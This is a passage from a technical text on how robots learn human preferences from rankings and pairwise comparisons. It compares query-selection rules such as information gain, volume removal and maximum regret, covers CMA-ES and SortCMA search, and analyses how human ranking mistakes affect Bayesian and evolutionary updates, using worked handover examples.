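Greedy selection provably removes a volume within a bound of what the best possible plan would remove. Bıyık and colleagues concede that this guarantee reveals little about learning, because identical trajectories remove as much volume as any query can. They claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in their 2019 paper but withdrew it in the 2020 journal version.

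The guarantee would require that a query never becomes more valuable after other queries are answered, and an unexpected answer can break this condition. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.95 to one weight vector and 0.05 to another, and the two predict opposite answers to a comparison, each with probability 0.95. The comparison has an expected gain of 0.17 bits. If the person gives the answer that the unlikely weights predict, both vectors become equally probable, and repeating the comparison would have an expected gain of 0.71 bits.

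The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's gain, for instance for the person's time, and stop when no query has a positive net gain. They prove that this rule is optimal, but only compared with series of queries fixed in advance. In the example above, a comparison with a penalty of 0.2 bits has a net gain of −0.03 bits, so the rule would stop. A robot that asked anyway, and asked again only after the surprising answer, would have an average net gain of about 0.015 bits. The rule is therefore a sensible heuristic that can stop slightly too early.

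Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can use an earlier demonstration to choose its queries. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, starting with the demonstration gave consistently but only slightly higher alignment.

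### Tests of information gain against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving on a highway, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a Fetch arm. They drew 100 random reward vectors and had simulated people answer pairwise comparisons. Both rules selected from the same 500,000 random queries and used the same kind of Bayesian update, so the difference in results comes from which queries they selected.

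Information gain reached high alignment faster in all four tasks. In a second version, the simulated people could also answer "about equal", which greatly helped volume removal. Two identical trajectories then no longer get the best score, because the robot can predict that the person will probably call them equal. With the experiment's settings, an identical pair removes a volume of 0.64, while a pair with three equally likely answers would remove 0.67. Information gain still did better in this version.

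The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on information-gain queries than on volume-removal queries, especially early on. However, Bıyık and colleagues reported in 2019 that the simulated people made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain queries than on random ones. The large difference in ease is therefore more because volume-removal queries were hard than because information-gain queries were unusually easy.

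The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch arm. Each participant answered 30 comparisons per task, 15 from each rule, in random order without knowing which rule had produced them. After each comparison, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two motions apart.

Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and the difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, participants in these two simulations watched one motion optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). Participants were first asked to rank the features by importance, to keep their answers consistent, so people without this preparation may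 answer less reliably.

These results may also explain part of the dissatisfaction in the earlier Fetch study by Palan and colleagues, which chose comparisons by volume removal. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons.

### Mediocre motions from a good estimate

Information gain has a drawback that the person can see. Dennler and colleagues derive it from the geometry of a linear reward. Let x = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂) be the difference between the features of two trajectories. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

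$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\omega \cdot x}}$$

The robot is most uncertain about the answer when this probability is 1/2 under its current estimate ω̂. This requires ω̂·x = 0, which means the two trajectories have equal estimated reward. In a longer ranking the same holds for every pair, so all the trajectories lie on a plane perpendicular to ω̂. This derivation uses a single estimate in place of the whole posterior, which is reasonable once the posterior is narrow.

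The person answers most reliably when ω·x is far from zero, which favours showing trajectories whose features differ widely. But this difference helps only in directions where the robot is still unsure of ω. If every plausible ω gives the two trajectories equal reward, the person will be guessing, however much the features differ.

Choosing trajectories that tie in estimated reward and are also far apart in feature space leads the robot to show low-reward trajectories. Ties alone don't cause this, since two excellent motions can also tie. Dennler and colleagues assume that the features fill a ball of radius 1. If ω̂ has length 1, the trajectories with estimated reward h form a slice through this ball, and two points on the slice can be at most 2√(1 − h²) apart. The slice is widest at h = 0, so the robot shows trajectories with an estimated reward of zero, although the best one has a reward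 of 1. As ω̂ approaches the true weights, the true rewards of these trajectories also approach zero.

Suppose only two weight vectors remain plausible for a person receiving a cup, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and they are equally probable. The most informative pair is then a fast handover with the cup held low, with feature values (0.71, −0.71), and a slow one with the cup held high, with feature values (−0.71, 0.71). If the true weights are (0.8, 0.6), these handovers have rewards of 0.14 and −0.14. The robot could already perform a handover with a reward of 0.99 by acting on its average estimate, but the person doesn't see this progress. In the simulations of Dennler and colleagues, information-gain queries had an average true reward of 0.00, whatever the number of features. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, citing a finding by Habibian and others that such questions can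 mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood them.

The robot can ask the person to rank informative motions and also show them, separately, the motion it currently predicts they would like best. In Dennler and colleagues' handover study, the robot showed this predicted best motion on request. The robot has to find that motion anyway to do the task, so showing it mainly adds viewing time. However, the person must still spend most of the session ranking motions they would never choose.

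Another option is to stop asking questions sooner. In the cup example, the person would pick the better of the two motions with probability only 0.57, and the answer would provide 0.014 bits of information. Requiring even a small minimum information gain per question would end the session there. The example also shows that questions chosen for information gain eventually become hard to answer, because the plausible weights come to agree so closely that every informative comparison is nearly a tie.

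The robot could also show better trajectories that are somewhat closer together. In this geometry, a slice at an estimated reward of 0.6 still allows 80% of the maximum separation, so the motions can be much better while being only modestly less distinct.

### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain can also waste some of them on differences in the weights that don't affect what the robot does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task and compared each with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to nearly the same path.

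Their rule looks for two plausible weight vectors that would be costly to confuse. Let L(ω, ω′) be the regret of a person with weights ω′ when the robot executes the best trajectory for ω. The robot finds the pair that maximises

$$b(\omega)\, b(\omega')\,\big[L(\omega, \omega') + L(\omega', \omega)\big]$$

where b is the posterior. It then shows the person the best trajectory for each of the two. Wilde and colleagues measure L as a proportion of the best attainable value, so that it does not depend on the scale of the reward. In practice, the robot samples a few hundred weight vectors, plans the best path for each in advance, and searches through the pairs.

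Each motion shown is therefore the best one for some plausible person. With the two weight vectors from the cup example, the robot would show handovers with rewards of 1 and 0.96 instead of 0.14 and −0.14. The person would pick the better handover with probability 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the information-gain pair. Near convergence, the regret rule therefore shows the person better motions but gets a less informative answer.

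Wilde and colleagues tested both rules on simulated users in three tasks, with ten queries per run and 200 runs per task. They measured path error, the extra cost of the learned path relative to the user's best one:

| Task | Information gain | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | slightly lower path error in the last two queries | lower path error between queries 2 and 8 |
| Driving, additional features | little progress after query 6; median error about 0.05 after query 10 | mean and median error close to 0 by query 8 |
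| Mobile robot, 19 features | median error 0 at query 8, but mean about 0.15 | nearly all runs converged after 5 queries; mean about 0.05 |

The regret rule outperformed information gain without estimating the weights more accurately. Information gain had the lower weight error in the four-feature task, and both rules estimated the weights equally poorly in the mobile-robot task. The regret rule's questions were also easier on average. In the first driving task, simulated users answered them correctly with a mean probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. The probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92 in the second driving task, and 0.99 for both rules in the mobile-robot task.

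In the driving tasks, the regret rule chose among optimal paths while information gain chose among random ones. Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain the optimal paths made no difference to the results, so the optimal paths do not seem to have given the regret rule an unfair advantage. The regret rule needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, which is slow for a robot arm with many joints. They did not test the rule with real people.

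A rule that targets behaviour in one situation may also fail to prepare the robot for others. In the four-feature driving task, path error in new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the training situation, compared with 0.28 with weight error. For the mobile robot, however, neither measure predicted performance between new start and goal positions. Its features recorded which marked areas it passed through, so it learned little from planning one route about areas that only another route would cross.

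Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(ω, ω′) that is high when two weight vectors agree in the relevant respect, such as how they rank a set of trajectories. The robot then picks the query that maximises

$$\sum_r p(r)\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega,\, \omega' \sim b(\cdot \mid Q, r)}\big[f(\omega, \omega')\big]$$

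The true weights are unknown, so the robot draws two weight vectors from the posterior it would have after answer r, one to stand for the truth and the other for the estimate. Once all plausible weights agree under f, no further question can help, even if the weights remain uncertain. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of ω. The robot can estimate the expression by reweighting its current samples, without drawing new ones for each possible answer or planning the best trajectory for each ω.

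The function f can refer to a different setting from the one where the person answers. One version measures how well each of two weight vectors predicts the preferences implied by the other on a chosen set of comparisons, which can come from the place where the robot will eventually work. Ellis and colleagues tested this with a simulated feeding robot. People compared motions of a Sawyer arm, and the robot had to learn where a different arm, the Jaco, should place the spoon. All three versions of their rule learned rewards that transferred better than those learned using information gain. The two versions tested in a synthetic task with 15 features also outperformed information gain there and in a text task, where preferences about writing in one Reddit forum had to carry over to another. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%.

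These results show that the robot learns more about a property when it chooses questions for that property, but not that people end up with better motions. Ellis and colleagues scored the learned rewards with the same measures of agreement that their rules optimise, and simulated people gave all the answers. In the text task, one version beat another on the measure that the other was designed to optimise, which Ellis and colleagues suspect is a side effect of choosing queries greedily. They also describe a rule by Lindner and others that selects queries for information about the differences between policies that might still be optimal.

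Information gain over the weights also remains in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still selects its comparisons this way.

### Several queries at once

All of these rules make the person wait after each answer while the robot updates the posterior and searches for the best next query, which can take seconds or longer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reduces this waiting by choosing queries in batches. With batches of ten, a session of 30 comparisons needs three rounds of computation instead of 30. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer different queries in parallel.

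The robot chooses every query in a batch without knowing the answers to the others, so it learns less per question than if it chose them one at a time. Larger batches save more time but increase this loss. The best batch is also hard to find, because an exact search must consider every combination of answers, and ten pairwise comparisons have 1,024 combinations.

Taking the ten queries with the highest information gain works badly because they are often near-copies of one another. In the running example, before any ranking, comparing A with C has an expected gain of 0.58 bits. Asking for this comparison twice in one batch has an expected gain of 0.86 bits, not 1.16, because the second answer partly repeats the first. Choosing only for variety also fails, because it includes queries whose answers the robot can already predict.

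Bıyık and colleagues balance the two aims with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members are individually valuable and unlike one another. The probability of choosing two equally valuable queries together is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor is 0.19 for a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a pair with a similarity of 0.1. In simulated robotics tasks, this method performed better than their simpler batch heuristics.

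## Searching for preferred trajectories with rankings alone

A derivative-free search has no distribution over reward weights, so it cannot choose queries by how informative they are likely to be. In CMA-ES, each ranking query is instead a step of the search and consists of the current candidate motions.

CMA-ES can search over any list of numbers that determines a behaviour, such as a trajectory's features or the settings of a motion planner. It draws candidates from a Gaussian called the search distribution, which has three parameters. The mean m is the centre of the search. The covariance matrix C sets its shape, which can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. The step size σ scales the whole distribution. Each round of sampling candidates, ranking them and updating the parameters is called a generation.

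### Sampling, ranking and moving the mean

Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the full update. A generation starts by drawing K candidates:

$$x_k = m + \sigma y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

The person ranks them, and each place in the ranking carries a fixed weight:

$$w'_i = \ln\frac{K+1}{2} - \ln i$$

The weights are positive for the top half of the ranking and negative for the bottom half. The algorithm divides the positive weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and uses the results wᵢ to move the mean:

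$$m \leftarrow m + c_m \sum_{i \le K/2} w_i\,(x_{i:K} - m)$$

Here x_{i:K} is the candidate ranked i-th, and the learning rate c_m is usually 1. When c_m = 1, the old mean cancels out and the new mean is the weighted average of the top half of the candidates.

In the running example, let the search start from an ordinary handover, with the mean at (0, 0), σ = 1 and C equal to the identity matrix. Suppose the four candidates are A, B, C and a new handover D, which has ordinary speed with the cup held low. Real draws would be less tidy. A person with weights (0.6, 0.8) who makes no mistakes ranks them as follows:

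| Place | Handover | Features | Weight before dividing | Weight used for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, high | (0, 1) | 0.916 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A, fast | (1, 0) | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| 3 | C, slow | (−1, 0) | −0.182 | 0 |
| 4 | D, low | (0, −1) | −0.470 | 0 |

The new mean is 0.80 × (0, 1) + 0.20 × (1, 0) = (0.20, 0.80), a high and slightly fast handover that the person has not yet seen. Its true reward is 0.76, compared with 0 for the old mean. Because the reward is linear, the next four candidates will also have an expected average reward of 0.76, if the robot can perform every motion it draws. The person therefore sees progress after one ranking, whereas queries chosen by information gain tend to stay near a reward of zero.

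### Reshaping and resizing the search

The covariance update makes the search wider in directions that have led to preferred candidates. Let y with the subscript i:K be the step from the old mean to the candidate in place i, measured in units of σ. Then

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_\mu \sum_{i \le K/2} w_i\, y_{i:K}\, y_{i:K}^{\top} + c_1\, p_c\, p_c^{\top}$$

The first term keeps most of the old shape. The second stretches the distribution along this generation's successful steps. The third stretches it along the evolution path p_c, a running total of the mean's recent moves:

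$$p_c \leftarrow (1 - c_c)\,p_c + \sqrt{c_c(2 - c_c)\,\mu_{\text{eff}}}\;\frac{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}{\sigma}$$

The constant μ_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, the same formula as the effective sample size. In the example it is 1.46.

The path accounts for the sign of each step, which the product y yᵀ loses because it is the same for a step and its opposite. If the mean moved up in height and then back down, the second term would stretch the search along height both times. In the path, opposite steps cancel and steps in a consistent direction add up. With 32 features and the default settings, steps that keep pointing the same way make the path about four times as long as random steps would.

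A second path, p_σ, controls the step size. CMA-ES computes it in the same way, but first rescales each move by C^(−1/2) so that every direction counts equally. It then compares the length of the path with the length expected if the rankings were random:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left[\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\|p_\sigma\|}{\mathbb{E}\|\mathcal{N}(0, I)\|} - 1\right)\right]$$

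A long path means that several steps went the same way and fewer, longer steps would have covered the distance, so σ grows. If the path is short, the steps are cancelling out, so σ shrinks. The damping constant d_σ limits how fast σ changes.

With Hansen's default constants, the example generation changes the speed variance in C from 1 to 0.83 and the height variance from 1 to 0.97. The path has length 0.81, shorter than the expected 1.25, so σ falls to 0.90. The next candidates have standard deviations of 0.82 in speed and 0.89 in height. The search is now a little narrower overall and slightly elongated along height, the direction in which it mostly moved.

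This calculation uses only positive weights. In the covariance update, Hansen's current default also gives negative weights to the bottom half of the ranking, which narrows the search along the directions of the worst candidates. Here the best and worst handovers, B and D, lie on the same axis, so the negative weights would undo part of the stretch along height.

Adapting the covariance matrix C takes many generations when there are many features, because the learning rates c₁ and c_μ are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of features. With four candidates per generation and four features, about 10% of the initial round shape remains in C after 30 rankings. With 32 features, 94% remains, so CMA-ES works almost entirely by moving its mean and changing its step size.

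### Why the order is enough

The reward appears in none of these formulas and affects the update only by determining how the candidates are ranked. If the person makes no mistakes, replacing the reward R with 2R + 5, R³ or any other strictly increasing function of R leaves the ranking unchanged, so the update is the same. The search therefore does not need the reward's offset or scale, which rankings leave undetermined, and the reward does not have to be linear.

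However, someone who follows the Plackett–Luce model makes fewer ranking mistakes if all their rewards double, so the search could take a different route.

The same update works whether the ranking comes from a person or from a measurement. Dennler and colleagues cite an exoskeleton study in which CMA-ES tuned the device's assistance to reduce the energy people used to walk.

Rank-based updates of this kind also follow from a general principle, which Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, call information-geometric optimisation (IGO). One obvious way to improve a search distribution is to change its parameters θ so that the average reward of its candidates rises. But an average requires numerical rewards, and a few extreme values can dominate it. IGO instead gives each candidate x a score W(x) based on the fraction of the current distribution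 that is better than x. For example, the score could be 1 for candidates in the top quarter and 0 for the rest. The parameters then move to raise the average score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta t\; \tilde{\nabla}_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\theta}\big[W(x)\big]$$

IGO holds the scores fixed during this step. If it recomputed them as θ changed, the average could never rise, because a quarter of any distribution lies in its own top quarter.

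The symbol ∇̃ denotes the natural gradient, the direction that raises the average score most for a given change in the distribution. IGO measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changing the distribution as little as possible for each improvement helps keep the candidates varied.

The robot estimates each candidate's score from its rank among the K candidates it drew. When P is a Gaussian, IGO yields a simplified CMA-ES that includes the mean update and the second term of the covariance update. IGO alone does not produce the evolution path, which Shih (2026) describes in *Learning From People* as acting like momentum or a prior.

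In an idealised version of IGO with infinitely many candidates and infinitely small steps, the reward needed to reach the top quarter of candidates is guaranteed never to fall if only that quarter scores. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) extends this result to any step size δt up to 1. With a finite number of candidates, progress depends on which ones are drawn, and Ollivier and colleagues suspect that staying reliably close to the idealised version would take more candidates than people normally use. A generation of four handovers can make the mean worse even if the person ranks them perfectly, for example when all four are worse than the old mean.

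The IGO theory also covers ties by averaging the weights over every order the tied candidates could have. Suppose the person ranks B first and D last but cannot choose between A and C. A and C then each get 0.10, the average of the weights for second and third place (0.20 and 0). Their effects on speed cancel, and the new mean is (0, 0.80).

### How the search distribution differs from a posterior

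Ollivier and colleagues describe the search distribution, "loosely speaking", as the current belief about where the best solutions lie. It describes which behaviours the robot will try next, unlike a posterior, which describes which reward weights the person might have. The two are easy to confuse because rankings update both.

The posterior over ω and the search distribution can change width in opposite directions. Suppose faster handovers are always better for this person and the robot's speed has no limit. Each ranking adds evidence that the weight on speed is positive, so the posterior narrows. Meanwhile, the mean of the search distribution keeps moving towards higher speeds, which lengthens the evolution path. This increases σ and widens the search distribution.

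Contradictory rankings can narrow the search distribution in CMA-ES, whereas they made the robot less certain in the earlier Bayesian example. There, the ranking B, A, C followed by A, B, C left the robot less certain than the first ranking alone. In the CMA-ES example above, σ rises slightly from 0.90 to 0.91 if the second generation moves the mean in the same direction as the first, but falls to 0.73 if it moves the mean in the opposite direction, because the two steps nearly cancel. A narrow search distribution therefore means that recent steps have stopped moving the mean in a consistent direction. This happens near the best motion, but it can also happen at a local optimum or when the person's answers conflict.

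Another difference is that the posterior uses every past ranking in full, while CMA-ES discards each ranking after using it to update m, C, σ and the two paths. Past rankings then influence the search only through these values, and their influence on C and the paths fades with each generation. If an engineer later finds that a feature is missing, a Bayesian robot that stored its trajectories and rankings can recompute the posterior with that feature. A search that kept only its current parameters has to continue from them or start again.

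Still, if the reward is linear and the features can take any value in a ball of radius 1, the direction of the search distribution's mean serves as an estimate of the weights ω. This is because the best point is then ω/‖ω‖, the point on the ball's surface in the direction of ω. After the single generation above, the mean's alignment with the true weights (0.6, 0.8) is 0.92.

The two families can make almost the same update from the first ranking. At ω = (0, 0), the gradient of the Plackett–Luce log-likelihood for the order B, A, C, D is (0.50, 1.83), which is less than two degrees from the direction of the new CMA-ES mean. This close match is partly due to the symmetry of the four candidates, but it shows that the methods differ mainly in how they use later rankings.

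The mean no longer determines ω when the set of possible features has another shape. If speed and height can each vary independently between −1 and 1, the best handover for anyone with two positive weights is (1, 1). The search would end at that same point for people with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.99). Both would get their best handover, but the robot could not tell them apart in a situation where speed and height conflicted.

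A bounded set of motions also causes a problem because sampling from a Gaussian can produce features that no real motion has. Hansen suggests redrawing such candidates only if the best solution is not too close to the boundary, but with a linear reward it always lies on the boundary. He also suggests evaluating the nearest possible candidate and subtracting a distance penalty from its reward, but a ranking provides no numerical reward. Replacing the candidate with the nearest possible one before the update is simple and suits a robot that picks motions from a stored set. However, Hansen warns that this can make the step size diverge or shrink too fast, because the update assumes Gaussian candidates. Limiting how far the replacement can lie from the mean seems to prevent the divergence.

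### Building a ranking from pairwise choices

By default, CMA-ES uses 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ candidates per generation for n dimensions, where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives eight candidates for four features and 14 for 32. Hansen advises against using fewer because performance suffers badly. But people would struggle to rank 14 robot motions, since few can keep that many in mind at once.

*Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (Keselman, Shih and colleagues, 2023) presents SortCMA, in which the person compares only two results at a time. SortCMA draws a generation of parameter settings, runs the robot's algorithm with each, and sorts the results with Timsort, an ordinary sorting algorithm. For each comparison in the sort, the person sees both results and picks one. The standard CMA-ES update then uses the finished ranking.

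Sorting needs fewer questions than comparing every pair because it assumes that the person's preferences are consistent. If the person prefers the first result to the second and the second to the third, the algorithm can place the first above the third without asking. Comparing every pair of 14 results would take 91 questions, whereas a sorting algorithm needs at least 36 on average when the results start in random order. But one wrong answer can put several results in the wrong place.

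When two results look equally good, the person can let a simple rule choose between them. IGO could handle the tie directly, but Shih explains that pycma, the software that SortCMA uses for CMA-ES, does not accept ties. Keselman and colleagues found that people often left the choice to the rule, and did so in nearly half of comparisons in later generations. This makes the questions less tiring, but the rule rather than the person then decides much of the late search.

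The person stops the search when the results are good enough. Each generation has its own winner, but the person has not yet compared winners across generations, so they choose the final setting through a last round of g − 1 comparisons among the g winners. In tests with deliberate answer errors, the largest losses often came from this round.

Keselman and colleagues used SortCMA to tune an Intel RealSense D435, a depth camera common on robots. The camera estimates distance by matching the images from two lenses, and 35 parameters control how it matches them and which measurements it rejects. Ordinary tuning requires accurate distances for a test scene, which are hard to obtain around edges and on shiny or transparent surfaces. It also requires a formula that weighs accuracy against coverage. With SortCMA, the user compared two depth images at a time and picked the one with more precise edges.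 If they tied, a rule favoured either the denser or the sparser image.

The search ran for 15 generations on one scene, both with and without the camera's laser, which projects extra texture to make matching easier. With the laser on, every candidate clearly showed a large V-shaped object by the fourth generation, and the handle of a mug was sharp by the sixth. The last five generations mainly adjusted the balance between coverage and stray measurements. Without the laser, the V took five generations to become clear, and the tuned settings produced sharp edges but left gaps in the white background.

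Tuning took about 30 minutes in each case. With the default 14 candidates per generation, 15 full sorts require at least 540 comparisons on average, or about one every three seconds. Users can keep up that pace with still images, which they can judge at a glance. Comparing two nine-second handovers takes at least 18 seconds, so 540 comparisons would take close to three hours.

The camera case shows that rankings alone can guide a search over 35 parameters without a model of the reward. Keselman and colleagues judged the images by eye and compared them only with the camera's default settings, so the case does not show how well SortCMA performs relative to other methods. They compared SortCMA with other ways of tuning in a separate study of robots navigating among pedestrians.

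### Comparing policies whose results vary

The discussion so far has assumed that a candidate gives the same result each time. A policy that reacts to its surroundings can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so comparing one run of each may favour the luckier policy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Busa-Fekete et al., 2014) addresses this by placing a racing algorithm inside an evolutionary search.

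Preference-based racing compares many runs of the candidate policies in pairs and keeps a confidence interval around each policy's winning rate. Once the intervals show that a policy almost certainly belongs among the best candidates, or almost certainly doesn't, the algorithm stops comparing it. The search then generates the next candidates from the selected policies. Like SortCMA, the method uses only comparisons, but it continues making them until it reaches a chosen level of confidence.

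Racing can take far more comparisons than a person would tolerate. Suppose one policy produces the better run 70% of the time. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for confidence intervals, the algorithm would need about 46 comparisons of that pair to be 95% confident that the policy wins more than half the time. A race is therefore easier to justify when a program makes the comparisons. When a person has to watch the robot, it makes more sense to use fixed trajectories or accept some errors in the ranking.

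### Star ratings against pairwise choices

A search that needs only the order of the candidates could also get that order from ratings. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, tested whether people teach better with ratings or comparisons. Thirty participants taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup attached to its hand. Fifty numbers described each arm movement, and everyone started from the same demonstration, in which the ball missed the cup.

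One group rated each movement from one to five stars. After every ten ratings, a variant of CMA-ES averaged the ten movements, giving more weight to those with better ratings. It used the ratings themselves, not only their order. The other group chose between two movements at a time. A simpler random search created one by adding a random change to the current movement and the other by subtracting the same change. The chosen movement became the new starting point.

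| | Pairwise choices | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of movements until the ball first landed in the cup | 18.9 | 36 |
| Average share of movements that landed the ball | 30% | 18% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but faster learning did not make the teaching feel better to participants, who gave the two systems similar scores for success, enjoyment, usability and workload.

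Because the groups used different search algorithms, Hindemith and colleagues repeated the experiment with cameras in place of people. The cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup. Each algorithm ran 30 times, and the pairwise advantage disappeared. The algorithm built for ratings landed the ball in the cup in 25% of its movements, compared with 19% for the pairwise search, and the time to the first hit did not differ significantly. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people gave better feedback when they compared movements than when they rated them.

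The second experiment makes it unlikely that the pairwise algorithm was simply better. But the cameras supplied exact distances, while people had only five possible ratings, so the coarse scale may explain part of the difference. Several participants also said that they gave five stars to a near miss early on, then reserved them for hits once the robot had landed the ball. None of those who made pairwise choices reported changing strategy. The study therefore supports asking people to compare motions, but it does not test CMA-ES with rankings.

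### When the candidates look alike

Rank-based search is still used with people. In 2026, Shih recommends SortCMA for problems with roughly 10 to 100 parameters and no useful numerical measure. She also extends the approach to a mixture of several Gaussians, because a single Gaussian can converge on only one solution and a person may want several to choose from. When one component settles on a good solution, it drops out and the others continue searching. On artificial test functions with more than a few dimensions, adding components made the search less efficient.

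More basically, people must be able to tell the candidates apart. Dennler and colleagues point out that draws from a Gaussian often lie close to its mean, so the motions look similar and people rank them less reliably. The problem grows as the search succeeds, because a smaller σ brings the candidates closer together. The frequent use of SortCMA's tie rule in later generations fits this explanation. Dennler and colleagues propose CMA-ES-IG, which draws many candidates from the CMA-ES search distribution and shows the person a few that are well spread out.

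## Mistaken rankings and conflicting preferences

A robot can receive contradictory rankings because the motions look similar, or because people press the wrong button, which can happen however different the motions look. Sometimes rankings conflict without anyone making a mistake, because two people with different preferences took turns ranking, or because one person wants a fast handover in the morning and a slow one at night. Each of these causes needs its own model of how people rank motions.

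The usual model for slips is a constant error rate, in which the person answers any comparison wrongly with probability p, however different the two motions are. At p = 0.5 the answers carry no information.

Under the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models, people make more errors when two motions have similar rewards. If the better motion's reward is higher by Δ, the person picks the worse one with probability 1 / (1 + e^{βΔ}). This is 48% for βΔ = 0.1, 27% for βΔ = 1, 4.7% for βΔ = 3 and less than 0.01% for βΔ = 10. However, these models don't account for the errors people make when two motions look alike but differ in reward. A person may care a lot whether the cup passes over their laptop and still miss it in a small video. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one type of noise that grows with the similarity of the trajectories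 themselves, and another that concentrates errors where the learned reward model is least certain. The second type would be a problem for a robot that picks its own queries, since it tends to ask about uncertain comparisons. Choosing queries by information gain favours easy questions, but this protects only against errors that the choice model predicts.

Repeating a question averages out mistakes, but when two people have opposite preferences, it only confirms that they disagree. The standard choice for conflicting preferences is a mixture model, which assumes that each of several reward functions produces a certain share of the rankings.

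### One wrong answer in a Bayesian update

Suppose a person's true weights on speed and height are (0, 3), with β = 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to these weights and one alternative, (3, 0). The person should prefer handover B, which holds the cup high, to handover A, which is fast. The gap βΔ is 3, so the person picks B with probability 0.953, but this time the person picks A by mistake.

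That answer has probability 0.047 under the true weights and 0.953 under the rival. The ratio is e³, so the odds against the true weights go from even to about 20 to 1. If the person later answers the same comparison correctly, the odds return to even, and another correct answer makes them about 20 to 1 in favour of the true weights. This person errs on such comparisons about once in 21 times, so correct answers soon outweigh the mistakes.

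The two answers cancel exactly because the candidates make equally strong and opposite predictions. Suppose instead that the rival is (3, 3), which gives speed and height equal weight and so predicts no preference between A and B. The wrong answer then multiplies the odds against the truth by 10.5, while each correct answer divides them by only 1.9, so the robot needs four correct answers to make up for one mistake.

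A mistake also changes what the robot asks next. With the rival (3, 0), the mistake reduces the expected information gain from comparing A with B from 0.72 bits to 0.16 bits. The robot now treats the matter as nearly settled and will probably ask about something else first, although other questions about speed and height can still expose the error.

The damage grows quickly with the reward gap. A wrong answer with βΔ = 10 shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000, and a mistake in a longer ranking can shift them even more. For example, a person who sees A, B, the slow handover C and the low handover D might read the list upside down and put D first, then C, A and B. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a person with weights (0, 3) gives this order about five times in a million, while a person with weights (0, −3) gives it 42% of the time. The ranking therefore shifts the odds between them by a factor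 of about 87,000. People misread lists more often than five times in a million, regardless of how much they like the motions.

A simple remedy is to assume that the person answers at random with a small probability ε and follows Plackett–Luce otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the upside-down list shifts the odds by a factor of about 190, and the wrong answer with βΔ = 10 shifts them by a factor of 39. However, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, because it levels off for weights that make the answer very unlikely, so the posterior can have several peaks.

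### The same mistakes in CMA-ES

CMA-ES has no odds to shift, so a mistake acts by moving the mean of the search distribution to the wrong place. The same person, who cares only about height, might rank the four handovers in any of these ways, starting from a mean of (0, 0):

| Ranking | What happened | New mean | Change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | no mistake | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.80 |
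| B, A, D, C | slip between the last two | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| A, B, C, D | slip between the first two | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| D, C, A, B | list read upside down | (−0.20, −0.80) | −0.80 |

Only the top half of the ranking moves the mean, so a mistake within the bottom half has no effect on it. Swapping the first two places reduces the progress in height by three-quarters. A fully reversed ranking moves the mean in the wrong direction, but only as far as a correct ranking would have moved it in the right direction. Because the rank weights are fixed, an implausible ranking has no more influence than a plausible one.

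The next generation starts from the misplaced mean. If the person ranks it correctly, the mean rises by about 0.7 and ends up close to where the search began, so the mistake has wasted two rankings.

The mistake also reduces the step size. The correcting move reverses the mistaken one, so σ falls to 0.73, as in the earlier example of opposite moves. With the default settings for two features, σ can fall by up to a quarter in one generation. If a series of reversals shrinks it far enough while the mean is still in a poor region, the mean will barely move afterwards, even if the person ranks every later generation perfectly.

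The step size σ can grow again, but slowly. If every later step were as long, relative to σ, as the one in the example, σ would grow by at most 18% per generation. At that rate, recovering from a tenfold reduction would take about 14 rankings, nearly half of the 30 that Dennler and colleagues allowed in their simulations.

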